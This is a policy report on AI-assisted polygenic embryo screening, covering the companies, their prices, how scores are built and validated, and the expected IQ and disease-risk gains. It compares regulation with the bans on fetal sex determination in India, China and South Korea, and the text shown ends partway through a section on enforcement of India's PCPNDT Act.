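# Governing AI-powered embryo screening: what the bans on fetal sex determination in India, China and South Korea suggest

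## Embryo testing and the laws against revealing the sex of a fetus

Preimplantation genetic testing (PGT) is the genetic testing of embryos from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) before a doctor places one in the womb. Laboratories began offering it in the early 1990s to couples at risk of passing on a serious inherited disease. Since 2019, American companies have sold a newer version that scores each of a couple's embryos for the risk of common illnesses such as diabetes and heart disease, and the parents then choose among them. The scores come from a predictor built by machine learning from the DNA and health histories of very large numbers of adults. Some companies also predict height or IQ.

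Much of the harm that critics fear, such as stigma for people with the unwanted traits, would come from how parents use the scores. Governments faced a similar problem when ultrasound let parents learn the sex of a fetus. Many families in India, China and South Korea aborted girls, and all three governments responded mainly by forbidding anyone to tell parents the sex. Those laws are the closest precedent for restricting embryo scores.

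### An IVF cycle and the three kinds of test

In an IVF cycle, a woman takes hormones so that several eggs ripen at once, a doctor collects the eggs, and laboratory staff mix them with sperm. According to Fertility Network UK's *Outline of a typical IVF cycle*, fertilisation takes about eighteen hours, and an embryo usually has four to eight cells two or three days after collection. It can stay in the laboratory for up to six days, by which time it should have become a blastocyst, a hollow ball of cells. The clinic transfers an embryo to the womb and can freeze the other good ones. Without genetic tests, an embryologist chooses among the embryos by how healthy they look under a microscope. Some clinics now use AI to help with that choice, as Scientific American's *Can AI help improve the chances of a successful IVF pregnancy?* describes. Those tools grade images of embryos, whereas the predictors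 this report discusses use DNA.

Genetic testing adds a biopsy, in which an embryologist removes a few cells from the blastocyst's outer layer, which will form the placenta. A blastocyst has about 100 to 150 cells, according to Genetic Alliance UK's *Pre-implantation genetic testing*. The embryo usually goes on to develop normally, though Britain's fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), warns in *Pre-implantation genetic testing for monogenic disorders (PGT-M)* that the procedure may damage some embryos beyond use. The clinic and the laboratory are often separate businesses. The University of Michigan's *Genetic Testing of Embryos* (2024), a fee sheet for 2024–25, lists $2,496 for the biopsy and states that an outside laboratory will test the cells and charge its own fees.

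PGT-M, the oldest of the three tests, looks for a known single-gene disorder that runs in the family, such as cystic fibrosis or Huntington's disease. It has been tied to sex from the beginning. The ethics committee of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) writes in *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026) that one of the first uses of embryo testing was to find out which embryos were male, so that carriers of diseases linked to the X chromosome could avoid having an affected son.

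PGT-A counts an embryo's chromosomes. An embryo with a missing or extra chromosome is less likely to become a baby, as the regulator HFEA explains in *Pre-implantation genetic testing for aneuploidy (PGT-A)*, so the test serves mainly to raise the odds of a pregnancy. It is also the most common embryo test. According to Fast Company's *The Baby Blueprint*, roughly 40% of IVF cycles include some genetic screening, and nearly all of that screening checks for chromosomal abnormalities.

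Polygenic embryo screening (PGT-P) gives each embryo polygenic scores, which sum the small effects of many genetic variants to predict disease risks or traits. PGT-M can usually tell a couple whether an embryo carries the family's disorder, but PGT-P gives only odds, and its predictions are much weaker for traits such as intelligence. PGT-P is useful only when a couple has several embryos to compare, and ASRM points out that many IVF cycles produce too few for a ranking to matter. Genomic Prediction, the first company to sell PGT-P, computes the scores from the same cells it uses for its PGT-A and PGT-M tests, so a couple who have already paid for a chromosome check can add the scores without a second biopsy.

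### The companies and what they charge

Genomic Prediction was founded in 2017 and began selling its LifeView test in 2019, according to Noema's *Optimized Offspring*. Its co-founder Laurent Tellier, who returned as chief executive in April 2026, says in *Laurent C.A. Melchior Tellier Returns to Original Role as CEO* (2026) that the company also coined the name PGT-P. The company reports only on disease: heart disease, diabetes, certain cancers and mental illness.

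Orchid, in California, also limits its screening to health. It reads more than 99% of an embryo's genome from five or six cells and reports the chromosome, single-gene and polygenic results together. Its price list charges $2,500 per embryo, so a couple with five embryos would pay $12,500.

Nucleus Genomics, in New York, launched its embryo service in June 2025 with Genomic Prediction as its partner, and it offers the widest range of predictions. NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) lists eye and hair colour, baldness, acne and left-handedness among them, and CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026) reports the company's claim that it also covers about 2,000 hereditary diseases. The company released a newer set of models, called Vitruvian, in September 2026, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics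 offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026). The service costs about $6,000 on top of IVF for up to 20 embryos, as the radio host Kim Komando reports in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says...* (2026).

Herasight followed Nucleus a month later, in July 2025, and predicts height, body mass index, longevity and IQ as well as disease. Its prices are less clear. NPR reports that the most expensive service on the market costs "as much as $50,000" but doesn't name the seller. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The practical guide to superbabies* says Herasight charges that much for its standard product and about $20,000 for a health-only version without IQ.

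This is on top of the cost of IVF, which is tens of thousands of dollars a cycle in the United States. The industry is still small. The companies told NPR in the spring of 2026 that they had scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, and that dozens of babies, possibly hundreds, had been born after screening. By comparison, more than 100,000 babies were born through IVF in the United States in 2024.

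ASRM holds that no clinic should offer PGT-P as a service yet and that choosing embryos for traits falls outside reproductive medicine, but American clinics may ignore this advice. The bioethicist Tetsuya Ishii compared the rules of ten countries in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* (2026) and found that only the United States had no specific regulation of embryo testing beyond professional opinions. Britain expressly bans PGT-P. Ishii infers from the general limits on embryo testing in Germany, France, China and four other countries that their rules "probably" do not permit it. The sociologist Sam Trejo writes in Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* that Germany and France have banned it, but Ishii's more careful wording is safer to rely on.

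### How parents came to learn the sex of a fetus

Sex determination means finding out the sex of a fetus or embryo, while sex selection means acting on that information.

Ultrasound made sex determination cheap and routine. Doctors recommend a scan at 18 to 22 weeks of pregnancy, mostly to check the fetus's development, and the operator can usually see the sex. Scans at 12 weeks are much less reliable, and in one study they identified the sex accurately in 79% of cases. The older alternative, chorionic villus sampling, takes tissue from the placenta. It is very accurate, but it carries a small risk of miscarriage and doctors generally avoid it before ten weeks. In 2011 laboratories in Hong Kong and the United States began to sell non-invasive prenatal testing, which needs only a sample of the mother's blood. Some of the DNA in that blood comes from the pregnancy, so Y-chromosome markers in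 it point to a boy. Bowman-Smart, Savulescu and colleagues (2019), in *Sex selection and non-invasive prenatal testing*, report that the blood test identifies sex correctly about 99% of the time and becomes dependable from around seven weeks. An earlier result matters to a couple who would end the pregnancy, because an early abortion is simpler, cheaper and easier to keep private.

Where families badly wanted sons, learning the sex of a fetus affected more than the choice of a name. Bowman-Smart and colleagues attribute this preference to the inheritance of property and family names through the male line, the dowry an Indian family pays when a daughter marries, and reliance on sons for income and farm labour in China. Smaller families strengthened this preference. A couple who expect six children will very probably have a son by chance, while a couple who want two, or whom the state allows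 only one, have a fair chance of having none. Consistent with this, women in China whose first child was a girl were more likely to have an ultrasound in later pregnancies. Access to ultrasound explains about 40 to 50 percent of the rise in China's sex ratio at birth from the 1980s on.

The sex ratio at birth is the number of boys born for every 100 girls. Without selection it is about 105, and a figure well above that is the usual evidence that parents are selecting. Indian statistics instead give the number of girls per 1,000 boys, so a higher number means less selection, and the natural level is roughly 952. Dividing 100,000 by the Indian figure converts it to boys per 100 girls. India's civil registration data for 2016 show 877 girls per 1,000 boys, or 114 boys per 100 girls. At the natural level, 114 boys would go with about 108.6 girls, so around 8% of the expected girls are missing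 from the records. Some of them may be alive but unregistered. The Indian system recorded only a little over 80% of births in those years, and in China parents had reason to hide daughters from officials who enforced the one-child policy.

A ban on sex-selective abortion is hard to enforce in India and China because abortion is legal there on other grounds, and a couple who want a son can give a different reason. Scans are easier to regulate because they require a machine and a trained operator who can lose a licence. India's Pre-Conception and Pre-Natal Diagnostic Techniques Act of 1994 (the PCPNDT Act) therefore bans sex determination as well as sex selection, China also outlaws sex determination, and South Korea forbade doctors to tell parents the sex of the fetus. Bowman-Smart and colleagues describe sex selection as still widespread in India and China, with weak enforcement. South Korea's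 ratio of male to female births rose until the early 1990s and then fell back to the natural level, though the ban may not have caused the fall.

### Five steps from embryo to choice

Writing about embryo tests in November 2026, Dusko Ilic asked where to draw the line between information and selection (Ilic (2026), in *Embryo testing*). Between an embryo and a decision there are in fact several places to draw one. The information passes through five steps:

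1. Sample: an embryologist removes cells from the embryo.
2. Raw data: a laboratory turns the cells into a sequence or genotype file, the raw embryo data, which nobody has yet interpreted.
3. Prediction: software turns the file into polygenic scores.
4. Disclosure: someone gives the scores to the parents.
5. Choice: the parents pick an embryo and a doctor transfers it.

In an ultrasound room, one person carries out the first four steps in a few minutes. With embryos, different firms can carry out different steps. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* describes how the partnership between Genomic Prediction and Nucleus worked at its launch. Genomic Prediction still tested only for health outcomes, but a customer could forward the raw data to Nucleus, which would add predictions for height, IQ and other traits. Parents could therefore get trait predictions that the laboratory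 itself did not provide.

Disclosing test results affects which embryos people choose more than their stated views on testing suggest. Edmond Awad and colleagues, whose results appear in the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *People say they would not want to test embryos* (2026), asked 735 American adults whether they would test embryos for four attributes. For heart disease, 79% said they would, compared with 65% for low IQ, 58% for antisocial behaviour and 55% for vision impairment. Another 732 people were not asked that question and instead had to choose between pairs of embryos after seeing information about them. A raised risk of heart disease made an embryo 40 percentage points less likely to be chosen, compared with 36 points for antisocial behaviour, 32 for low IQ and 19 for impaired vision. Results from 623 adults in China showed the same pattern, with slightly larger gaps. The embryos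 were hypothetical, and the scenarios presented every attribute in the same format, which made the behavioural predictions look far better than they are between siblings. Still, if real patients behave at all similarly, a report that lists every score will influence couples who would not have asked for many of them.

Rules can apply at any of the five steps, and it helps to ask whom or what each rule binds and which act it forbids.

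A clinic-level control is a rule enforced on the fertility clinic, laboratory or doctor, such as a licence condition. It can apply to the sample, the release of raw data, the conversation in which a doctor gives the results, and the embryo transfer. A model-level control is a rule enforced on the predictor's training data, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or the software that runs it. It applies only to the prediction step.

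A disclosure ban forbids producing a piece of information or telling it to someone, so it acts on the prediction and disclosure steps. The bans on fetal sex determination are of this type. A use ban forbids acting on the information, whoever produced it, so it acts on choice. British licence condition T88, quoted in the HFEA's *PGT-P is not lawful in the UK*, is both a clinic-level control and a use ban. It forbids a clinic to transfer an embryo that has undergone a genetic test the HFEA, the regulator, has not authorised. The HFEA adds that data protection law gives patients no automatic right to an embryo's raw data, so a clinic can also restrict disclosure by withholding that data.

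Blocking one step may lead people to find another route, a shift known as substitution. The blood test for fetal sex reached India this way, in home kits that women mailed to laboratories in the United States, where the PCPNDT Act did not apply. Bowman-Smart and colleagues doubt that this changed India's sex ratio much, since few families could afford it. Prediction models can be easier to send abroad than blood samples. In October 2025 Nucleus Genomics announced that it was publishing the weights of a model called Origin, a practice known as open weights. Anyone with a copy of such a model and an embryo's raw data can make the predictions without a clinic or a company.

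## How a polygenic predictor scores embryos and how much it tells parents

Nucleus could publish Origin as a file because a polygenic predictor is little more than a long table of numbers, one for each genetic variant. Building the table takes the DNA and health records of hundreds of thousands of people. Scoring an embryo with it then takes only multiplication and addition. How much the score tells parents depends on how well it distinguishes between siblings and on how many embryos the couple have.

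### Building the table of weights

Building a polygenic predictor starts with a genome-wide association study, in which researchers take a large group of people whose DNA and traits they know and test one genetic variant at a time. A variant is a position in the genome where some people carry one DNA letter and others carry another. Everyone inherits one copy of the position from each parent, so a person carries zero, one or two copies of a given letter, or allele. For each variant, the researchers fit a straight line of the trait against this allele count, and the slope estimates how much the trait changes with each extra copy. They adjust for age, sex and ancestry. Without the ancestry adjustment, a variant that happens to be common in a taller population would look as if it caused height.

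The effects of individual genetic variants are tiny, so studies need very large samples to estimate them. Studies of cognition have grown from fewer than 10,000 people to more than a million. Much of the data comes from UK Biobank, a research project that holds the DNA and health records of about half a million volunteers.

Adding up the raw slopes would give a poor score. Neighbouring variants are usually inherited together, so one variant that affects the trait makes dozens of its neighbours look important, and a plain sum would count the same effect dozens of times. Much of each slope is also noise. *An Open-Source Repo for Embryo Selection, Validated on OpenSNP* names three methods that correct for these problems, and all three can work from the published table of slopes without anyone's individual DNA.

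- Lassosum uses penalised regression. It looks for the weights that give the smallest prediction error plus a charge for the total size of the weights. Every weight above zero has to earn its place, and most end up at zero.
- LDpred uses Bayesian shrinkage. It starts from an assumption about how effects are distributed, for example that only a small share of variants have any effect at all, and combines that assumption with the measured slope. Weakly supported effects shrink towards zero and well-supported ones keep most of their size.
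- SBayesRC, a newer Bayesian method, also uses what biologists know about each stretch of DNA. If two neighbouring variants have equal statistical support, the one in a stretch that evolution has conserved, or that is active in the relevant tissue, gets more of the weight.

Herasight built its cognitive-ability score with SBayesRC. It trained the score mainly on the results of 182,276 UK Biobank volunteers on a test of 13 verbal and numerical questions, and added published results for related traits. It kept siblings out of the training data so it could later test the score on them.

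To score an embryo, a predictor multiplies each variant's weight by the number of copies the embryo carries and adds up the products. With three variants weighted 0.02, −0.01 and 0.03, an embryo that carries two, one and zero copies scores 0.03, and a sibling with one, one and two copies scores 0.07. Real scores use up to about seven million variants. Companies call their predictors AI, and machine learning does set the weights, but The Infinitesimal's *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil* describes the final score as a weighted sum, or very close to one. A more complex model would add little, since studies of twins and siblings suggest that almost all the signal for these traits is linear.

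Parents can't interpret a raw sum of 0.07, so the company compares it with the scores of a reference group of similar ancestry and states how many standard deviations it lies from the group's average. (The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average.) For a trait, the company then multiplies this number by the score's correlation with the trait and by the trait's own standard deviation. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so with a correlation of 0.4, an embryo whose score is one standard deviation above average is predicted to have an IQ 6 points above average. For a disease, the company uses a statistical model to turn the score into odds, which it combines with how common the disease is and sometimes with the family's history.

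Most traits are hard to predict with polygenic scores. In 2022, Tanigawa and colleagues built scores for 813 traits using data from about 269,000 White British volunteers, and the average score explained 1.6% of the differences between people, according to The Infinitesimal. The scores that companies advertise most, such as those for height, type 2 diabetes and IQ, are among the best available.

### Reading an embryo's genome from a few cells

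A cell holds six or seven trillionths of a gram of DNA, so a biopsy of five to ten cells yields only tens of trillionths. Laboratory staff have to copy this DNA many times before a machine can read it, but some stretches are copied much more than others, and some are lost. If the DNA from one parent is lost at some position, the embryo can appear to carry two identical letters there when it carries two different ones.

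The parents' genomes fill most of these gaps, because nearly all of an embryo's DNA comes from its parents. Each chromosome it inherits from a parent is a patchwork of that parent's two versions, usually with only a few switches between them. Once a laboratory has read both parents' genomes in full, it only has to work out which version the embryo has in each stretch. A handful of readings scattered along the stretch can show which one it is, and the parent's sequence supplies the letters in between.

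The data from an ordinary chromosome check, PGT-A, are enough to score an embryo. PGT-A reads a very small fraction of the genome, because counting chromosomes takes only a rough tally of how many DNA fragments come from each one. Herasight's *ImputePGTA* announces a method that combines this sparse data with whole-genome sequencing of the parents to reconstruct each embryo's genome. The company presents it as a way for couples anywhere to get its IQ and disease predictions through their local IVF clinic. Any method that fills gaps from the parents' genomes misses new mutations, which neither parent carries, but these contribute very little to a polygenic score.

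Errors in reading an embryo's DNA are now a minor part of the uncertainty in its score. Disease scores computed from embryo biopsies agreed closely with scores computed from samples of the children later born, with a squared correlation of 0.947. The more important consequence for a regulator is that a clinic that has never offered PGT-P may already hold everything a scoring company needs except the parents' DNA, which they can supply themselves.

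### The gain from choosing the best of several embryos

According to The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the benefit of choosing by score depends on how much a couple's embryos vary and how accurate the score is within a family. The more embryos a couple has, the further the highest score tends to be above their average.

If a trait has a standard deviation of σ and the score explains a share R² of its variance, the predictions have a standard deviation of σ × √R² across the whole population. For IQ, with σ = 15 and R² = 0.16, that is 15 × 0.4, or 6 points.

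Embryos from one couple vary less in their scores than people across the population do. If an allele makes up a fraction p of all copies in the population, the variance of the allele count (the square of its standard deviation) is 2p(1 − p). Within one family, chance determines only which of each parent's two copies the embryo receives. A parent with exactly one copy of the allele passes it on with probability ½, which adds a variance of ¼. A parent with no copies or two adds none. The chance that a parent has exactly one copy is 2p(1 − p), so on average the two parents together contribute 2 × 2p(1 − p) × ¼ = p(1 − p), which is half the population variance. The variance of the whole score is also halved, so its standard deviation is multiplied by √½, or about 0.71. In the IQ example, it drops from 6 points to 4.2.

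The last factor, E(n), is the value that the highest of n random draws from a standard bell curve takes on average. It is 1.16 for five draws and 1.54 for ten. The whole formula is:

expected gain = σ × √R² × √½ × E(n)

With five embryos, the average gain in IQ over an embryo picked at random is 15 × 0.4 × 0.71 × 1.16, or about 4.9 points. A clinic that picks embryos by their appearance under the microscope is picking more or less at random with respect to IQ.

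| Embryos to choose from | Best embryo against a random pick | Best embryo against the worst |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 IQ points | 4.8 IQ points |
| 3 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 13.1 |
| 20 | 7.9 | 15.8 |

Each extra embryo adds less than the one before. Going from two embryos to five adds 2.5 points, while going from ten to twenty adds 1.4.

Published estimates of the gain disagree mostly because the predictors differ in accuracy. Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that the best embryo would be at most about three IQ points or three centimetres above the couple's average, according to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*. Older modelling puts the gain from five embryos at 2.5 points, which fits the formula if the score explains about 4% of the variation. The essay *Embryo selection* puts the share of IQ differences that common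 variants could ever explain at 33% or more, which gives about 9 points for the best of ten embryos.

An average gain is also a poor guide to one child's IQ. Siblings differ in IQ for many reasons that the score does not capture. If their IQs correlate at about 0.5, as they roughly do, those other differences have a standard deviation of nearly 10 points, twice the average gain from choosing among five embryos. For two embryos taken at random from the same couple, the one with the higher score would turn out to have the higher IQ about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Karavani and colleagues tested height scores in 28 families with grown children. The child with the highest predicted height was the tallest in only seven families, and was shorter than the family's average in five. Height scores have improved since then, but choosing among siblings still involves this kind of uncertainty.

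### The claim of a 14-point gap

By November 2026 the press had widely reported Nucleus's headline claim for its Vitruvian models. The company's founder, Kian Sadeghi, wrote on X that the intelligence model could "optimise" embryo DNA by up to 14 IQ points, almost a full standard deviation, according to InfoVaticana's *Nucleus, la empresa de embriones respaldada por el fondo de Thiel, asegura* (2026). A parent could easily read this as a promise that their child will score 14 IQ points higher.

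Nucleus's headline figure of 14.3 points is the expected difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos, as Radar Digital explains from the company's technical document. For five embryos, the expected difference is 10.8 points. Nucleus's own method puts the best of ten embryos 7.2 points above an average one, about half the headline figure.

Nucleus's numbers are consistent with the formula above. The company reports that its model explains about 19% of the variation in cognitive ability. With R² = 0.19, the predictions for one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 4.6 points, and the gap between the best and worst of ten is 14.2 points. The problem is the comparison the company advertises. The best-to-worst gap would be the benefit only for a couple who would otherwise have picked the worst embryo, which nobody can identify without scores. With five embryos,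 a more realistic number for many patients, choosing the highest-scoring one gains about 5.4 points over a random pick.

The computational biologist Lior Pachter also objects to the arithmetic. He argues that the 10.8-point figure assumes people choose partners without regard to the trait, an assumption he says is false for cognitive traits and contradicts the scientific paper behind the calculation. His objection concerns the factor √½, because when people tend to have children with partners whose scores resemble their own, more of the variation lies between families and less within them. If the parents' scores correlate at m, the share within families settles at (1 − m)/2 instead of ½. A correlation of 0.2 would cut the 10.8 points to about 9.7, with everything else unchanged. This correction is much smaller than the one from comparing the best embryo with the average instead of the worst.

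All of these figures are projections. Nobody has measured the IQ of people born after this kind of selection, and the first children born after any polygenic screening are still of primary-school age. Sadeghi told CBS News that the company's predictors forecast longevity from an embryo's DNA better than any earlier genetic model. When accused of creating superhumans, he answers that "DNA is not destiny". That describes the science fairly, but it fits awkwardly with the advertising.

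### How well scores work between siblings

A polygenic score usually predicts better among strangers than among siblings. Parents pass on genes and also provide a home, so a variant that makes parents more educated can appear to make their children more intelligent even if it affects them only through the home environment. Differences in ancestry and people's tendency to have children with similar partners can also inflate a score's accuracy among strangers. Siblings share parents and ancestry, and the genetic differences between them are random. Within-family validation therefore removes most of these distortions by measuring how much siblings differ in a trait for a given difference in their scores.

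Herasight ran this test for its cognitive-ability score on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, all of European ancestry. Among unrelated people, the score had a correlation of 0.406 with test results, explaining about 16.4% of the differences in those results. Between siblings, the correlation was 0.355, or 88% as strong. In an American study of children aged nine and ten, which included 736 pairs of siblings and twins, the correlation was 0.380 among unrelated children and 0.363 between siblings.

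The company then adjusts the results upwards, a step its critics and defenders disagree about. The UK Biobank test takes a few minutes, and people who take it twice often get different results. This random error makes the measured relationship weaker than the real one, so Herasight divides by a factor that reflects how repeatable the test is and gets 0.456 between siblings. Defenders argue that genes influence a person's ability, not their luck on one short test, and that an IQ gain should refer to ability. The adjustment is standard in psychology, and a separate statistical model gave about 0.44 in both samples. But the result depends on the repeatability estimate, and a mistake in that estimate would also distort the advertised gain. With five embryos, the unadjusted figure implies a gain of 4.4 IQ points and the adjusted one 5.6.

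Outsiders also can't check the score itself. Herasight withheld the details of how it built the predictor because they underlie a commercial product. One of the three reviewers strongly recommended rejecting the paper for that reason. The editors accepted it but acknowledged that nobody can independently verify the accuracy figures without those details. To partly address this concern, the company ran the same tests on a score built from public data and reports that its main conclusions held.

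Other cognitive scores have done worse. Researchers who followed siblings from childhood into early adulthood found that scores for intelligence and educational traits lost about half their predictive power within families. If a score explains 16% of the differences among strangers but 8% between siblings, the gain from five embryos drops from 4.9 points to 3.5. Herasight left data on years of schooling out of its predictor because predictions based on such data lose so much accuracy within families.

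Disease scores seem to weaken less within families. Herasight's *Development and validation of polygenic scores for within-family prediction of disease risks* covers 17 diseases and reports that the scores explained up to 21% of the variation in risk, with the highest figure for type 2 diabetes. It also notes that very few disease scores had been tested within families before. Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* concludes from the company's own tests that its predictors work for choosing embryos and are the best on the market. Orchid ran a similar analysis on the diseases in its panel and reports that its disease scores predict about as well between siblings as in the general population, though it accepts that some scores weaken within families.

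Nucleus's Origin is a set of nine disease scores, including Alzheimer's disease, breast cancer, coronary artery disease, hypertension and prostate cancer. Cordogan, Starr and colleagues (2025) describe them in *Within- and Between-Family Validation of Nine Polygenic Risk Scores*, which pools association studies of about 1.5 million people. Sadeghi is one of the paper's thirteen authors. Most of the evidence on commercial scores comes from the firms that sell them, as it does for all three companies here.

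### Relative and absolute risk

A couple might want disease scores even when no known single-gene disorder runs in the family. *From Genotype to Phenotype* (2021) gives the example of families with a history of breast cancer, the great majority of which carry no risk variant in the BRCA genes but do have raised polygenic risk. PGT-M can't help families without such a variant, but PGT-P can at least rank their embryos.

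Companies usually state the benefit as a relative reduction. Nucleus Genomics' *Genomics Goes Public* promises a risk reduction of more than 50% in common diseases such as Alzheimer's, diabetes and cancers "with just five embryos". Orchid reports that the lowest-risk embryo's risk of coronary artery disease is on average 35% below the parents' baseline, and adds that some families will see a reduction of 50%, some 20% and some no meaningful reduction. How much such a reduction matters depends on the starting risk.

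To turn accuracy into risk, geneticists assume that everyone has an underlying liability to a disease, a bell-shaped total of all the influences on it, and that people above some threshold fall ill. The 21% for type 2 diabetes is a share of the variation in this liability. If 10% of people in the couple's population develop the disease, the score works as well between siblings as among strangers, and the couple transfer the lowest-risk of five embryos, the child's average risk falls from 10% to about 4.4%. That is a relative reduction of 56% and an absolute reduction of 5.6 percentage points, or about one case avoided for every 18 couples. For a disease that affects 1% of people, an equally accurate score would give a larger relative reduction, 73%, but an absolute reduction of only 0.7 percentage points, or one case avoided for about every 140 couples.

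Type 1 diabetes shows the same pattern in real data. Among adult siblings whose health was already known, researchers who picked the sibling with the lower predicted risk found 45% to 72% fewer cases than with random picks. But among real sibling embryos, the gap in absolute risk was below 10%, because the disease is rare.

The benefit also depends on how parents use the scores. The Infinitesimal compares two 2021 studies that modelled this, by Lencz and colleagues and by Turley and colleagues. Avoiding only the embryos with very high risk would lower a couple's relative risk by less than 10%, while always choosing the lowest-risk embryo could lower it by close to 50% with some scores.

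A couple also cannot get the full reduction for every disease at once, since the embryo with the lowest risk of diabetes seldom has the lowest risk of cancer. If the couple in the example weigh four unrelated diseases equally, each as common and as predictable as the first, the risk of each falls from 10% to about 7% instead of 4.4%, but they get that smaller reduction for all four. An analysis of 11,883 pairs of siblings likewise found that choosing by a combined score simultaneously lowered the risk of all the diseases tested. Companies make the trade-off for parents by combining the risks into one number. Astral Codex Ten describes Genomic Prediction's "embryo health score" and Herasight's longevity index, which the company says gives most people one to four extra years of healthy life. When the blog's author tried the index on twenty embryos, the healthiest gained 1.66 years. The weight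 of each disease in such an index is a value judgement, and parents who see only the total may not notice that someone has made it for them.

### Failed transfers, ancestry and other traits

The formula assumes that the highest-scoring embryo becomes a child, but many transfers fail, and the couple then move to the next embryo on the list. With five embryos and a score that explains 16% of IQ differences, the second-ranked embryo is on average 2.1 points above a random pick, and the third has no average advantage. If each transfer had an even chance of leading to a birth, the average gain among couples who end up with a child would fall from 4.9 points to 2.8. Some couples also lose embryos earlier, during biopsy or freezing or because the chromosome check finds a fault. *Embryo selection* modelled these losses for two real groups of IVF patients. With the best score available in 2016, choosing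 among ten embryos would in theory have gained about 3 points, but the feasible gains in the two groups were 0.39 and 0.68 points.

The gain is smaller for a large share of the world's couples because of their ancestry. Most association studies recruit people of European descent, and which variants are inherited together differs between populations, so a variant that marks a nearby cause in one group may mark it poorly in another. In the American study of children, Herasight's cognitive score kept 66% of its strength among African Americans and 59% among East Asian Americans, compared with European Americans, which reduces the gain proportionally from 4.9 points to about 3.3 and 2.9. The score kept 89% of its strength among Hispanic children. The figure for South Asians was 88%, but it came from only 42 children and is too uncertain to rely on.

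This gap matters for India and China, where the market could be large. Nucleus tested its intelligence model on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry, and in March 2026 it announced joint ventures in India and the Middle East, according to Simplify's *Nucleus Genomics*. More varied training data helps. When Orchid added data from Biobank Japan and other sources to its models for eight diseases, prediction among East Asians improved by 53.6%. A population can't benefit in this way if neither it nor a related population has a biobank.

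Choosing an embryo for one trait can also change another, because many genetic variants affect several traits, which geneticists call pleiotropy. If the scores for two traits correlate at 0.2, picking the best of five embryos on the first raises the second by an average of 0.2 × 1.16, or about a quarter of a standard deviation of the embryos' scores. This could be a benefit, such as healthier blood pressure, or a harm, such as a higher risk of psychiatric illness. Critics of IQ selection worry most about autism and anorexia, which share some genetic influences with high cognitive ability or education.

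Herasight looked for such side effects in about 6,000 of the American children. A higher cognitive score was associated with fewer symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, fewer psychotic-like experiences and fewer sleep problems, and had no reliable link with autistic traits. In up to 17,661 sets of siblings in UK Biobank, a higher score also tended to go with lower risk of heart and metabolic diseases, though only the link with high blood pressure passed a strict statistical test.

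These results are reassuring about large harms, but they leave gaps. The children were nine or ten, too young for most cases of anorexia or schizophrenia to have appeared, and Herasight compared them across families rather than between siblings. The sibling data contained only 461 cases of Alzheimer's disease, too few to detect a modest effect. Between siblings, a higher score was associated with more education, higher income and better self-reported health, but the company found no significant link with general happiness or job satisfaction.

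## India's ban: what the law controls and how it has been enforced

An ultrasound scan can usually show the sex of a fetus, whereas a polygenic score gives parents only odds. India has spent thirty years trying to stop doctors from revealing fetal sex. The PCPNDT Act makes doing so punishable by prison and lets officials close a clinic before any trial. But convictions are rare, and most routine checks are of forms.

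### From a state law to a national one

The law began in Maharashtra, the western state that includes Mumbai. The state passed an Act on prenatal tests in 1988, after activists and non-governmental organisations campaigned against the abortion of female fetuses, according to *Decentred regulation* (Hunter, Murray and colleagues, 2022), a study of private healthcare there. Parliament followed with a national Act in 1994, which came into force in 1996. An amendment in 2003 extended it to methods used before conception, such as sorting sperm by sex, and gave the Act its present name.

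Parliament restricted prenatal testing without banning it. The Supreme Court of India's judgment in *State of Uttar Pradesh and Another v. Brij Pal Singh and Another* (2026) reproduces Parliament's stated aims, which included permitting prenatal tests for specific genetic disorders at registered institutions. Doctors need scans to check a fetus's development, and the same scans can show its sex, so the law allows them but forbids operators to look for the sex or reveal it.

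### Registration, records and the ban on telling

The Act bans disclosing fetal sex, and officials enforce it mostly through controls on clinics. Every genetic counselling centre, laboratory and clinic must register, and so must anyone who uses an ultrasound machine on pregnant women. In the mid-2000s a clinic had to renew its registration every three years and register the same machine again if it moved premises.

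For each scan of a pregnant woman, the clinic fills in a record called Form F. Section 4(3) of the Act makes the person who does the scan responsible for keeping the record complete. If it contains a gap or an error, the law presumes that this person has broken section 5 or section 6 unless they prove otherwise, as RawLaw explains. Section 5 requires the woman's written consent to a test and forbids anyone to communicate the sex of the fetus, and section 6 forbids determining it. A doctor can therefore face the same charge for a badly kept form as for telling a couple the sex of their fetus.

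Bodies called appropriate authorities enforce the Act. Each state authority has three members: a senior health official, a woman who represents women's organisations and a government lawyer. District authorities handle most of the daily work. They grant and cancel registrations, summon witnesses, search premises and seize machines and records. They must start investigating a complaint within 24 hours and finish within 48. Each authority has an advisory committee of doctors, social workers, a lawyer and an information officer. A court can try an offence only after a complaint by the authority, by an officer authorised by it or the government, or by a person or social organisation that has given the authority fifteen days' notice.

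According to the legal blog Court Kutchehry's *Why Misuse of Portable Ultrasound Machines for Sex Determination Can Land You*, a first offence carries up to three years in prison and a fine of up to Rs 10,000, roughly $100. Repeat offenders face heavier penalties. Families who ask for the test are also liable, according to the blog. For doctors, the greater threat is to their licence. Under section 23(2), the authority reports the doctor's name to the state medical council, according to the health minister's 2013 reply to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament. The council can then suspend the licence. Section 22 bans advertisements for sex determination, and since 2016 a government agency has worked to remove them from the internet.

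### Cases and convictions

The government publishes its enforcement figures mainly in answers to members of parliament, which draw on quarterly reports from the states. Rajya Sabha's *Sex determination tests* (2020), an answer in the upper house, gives the fullest set. By March 2020 the authorities had filed 4,641 court cases, of which 3,107 were pending. The courts had decided the other 1,534 and convicted in 607 of them, about 40%, and 142 doctors had lost their licences after convictions.

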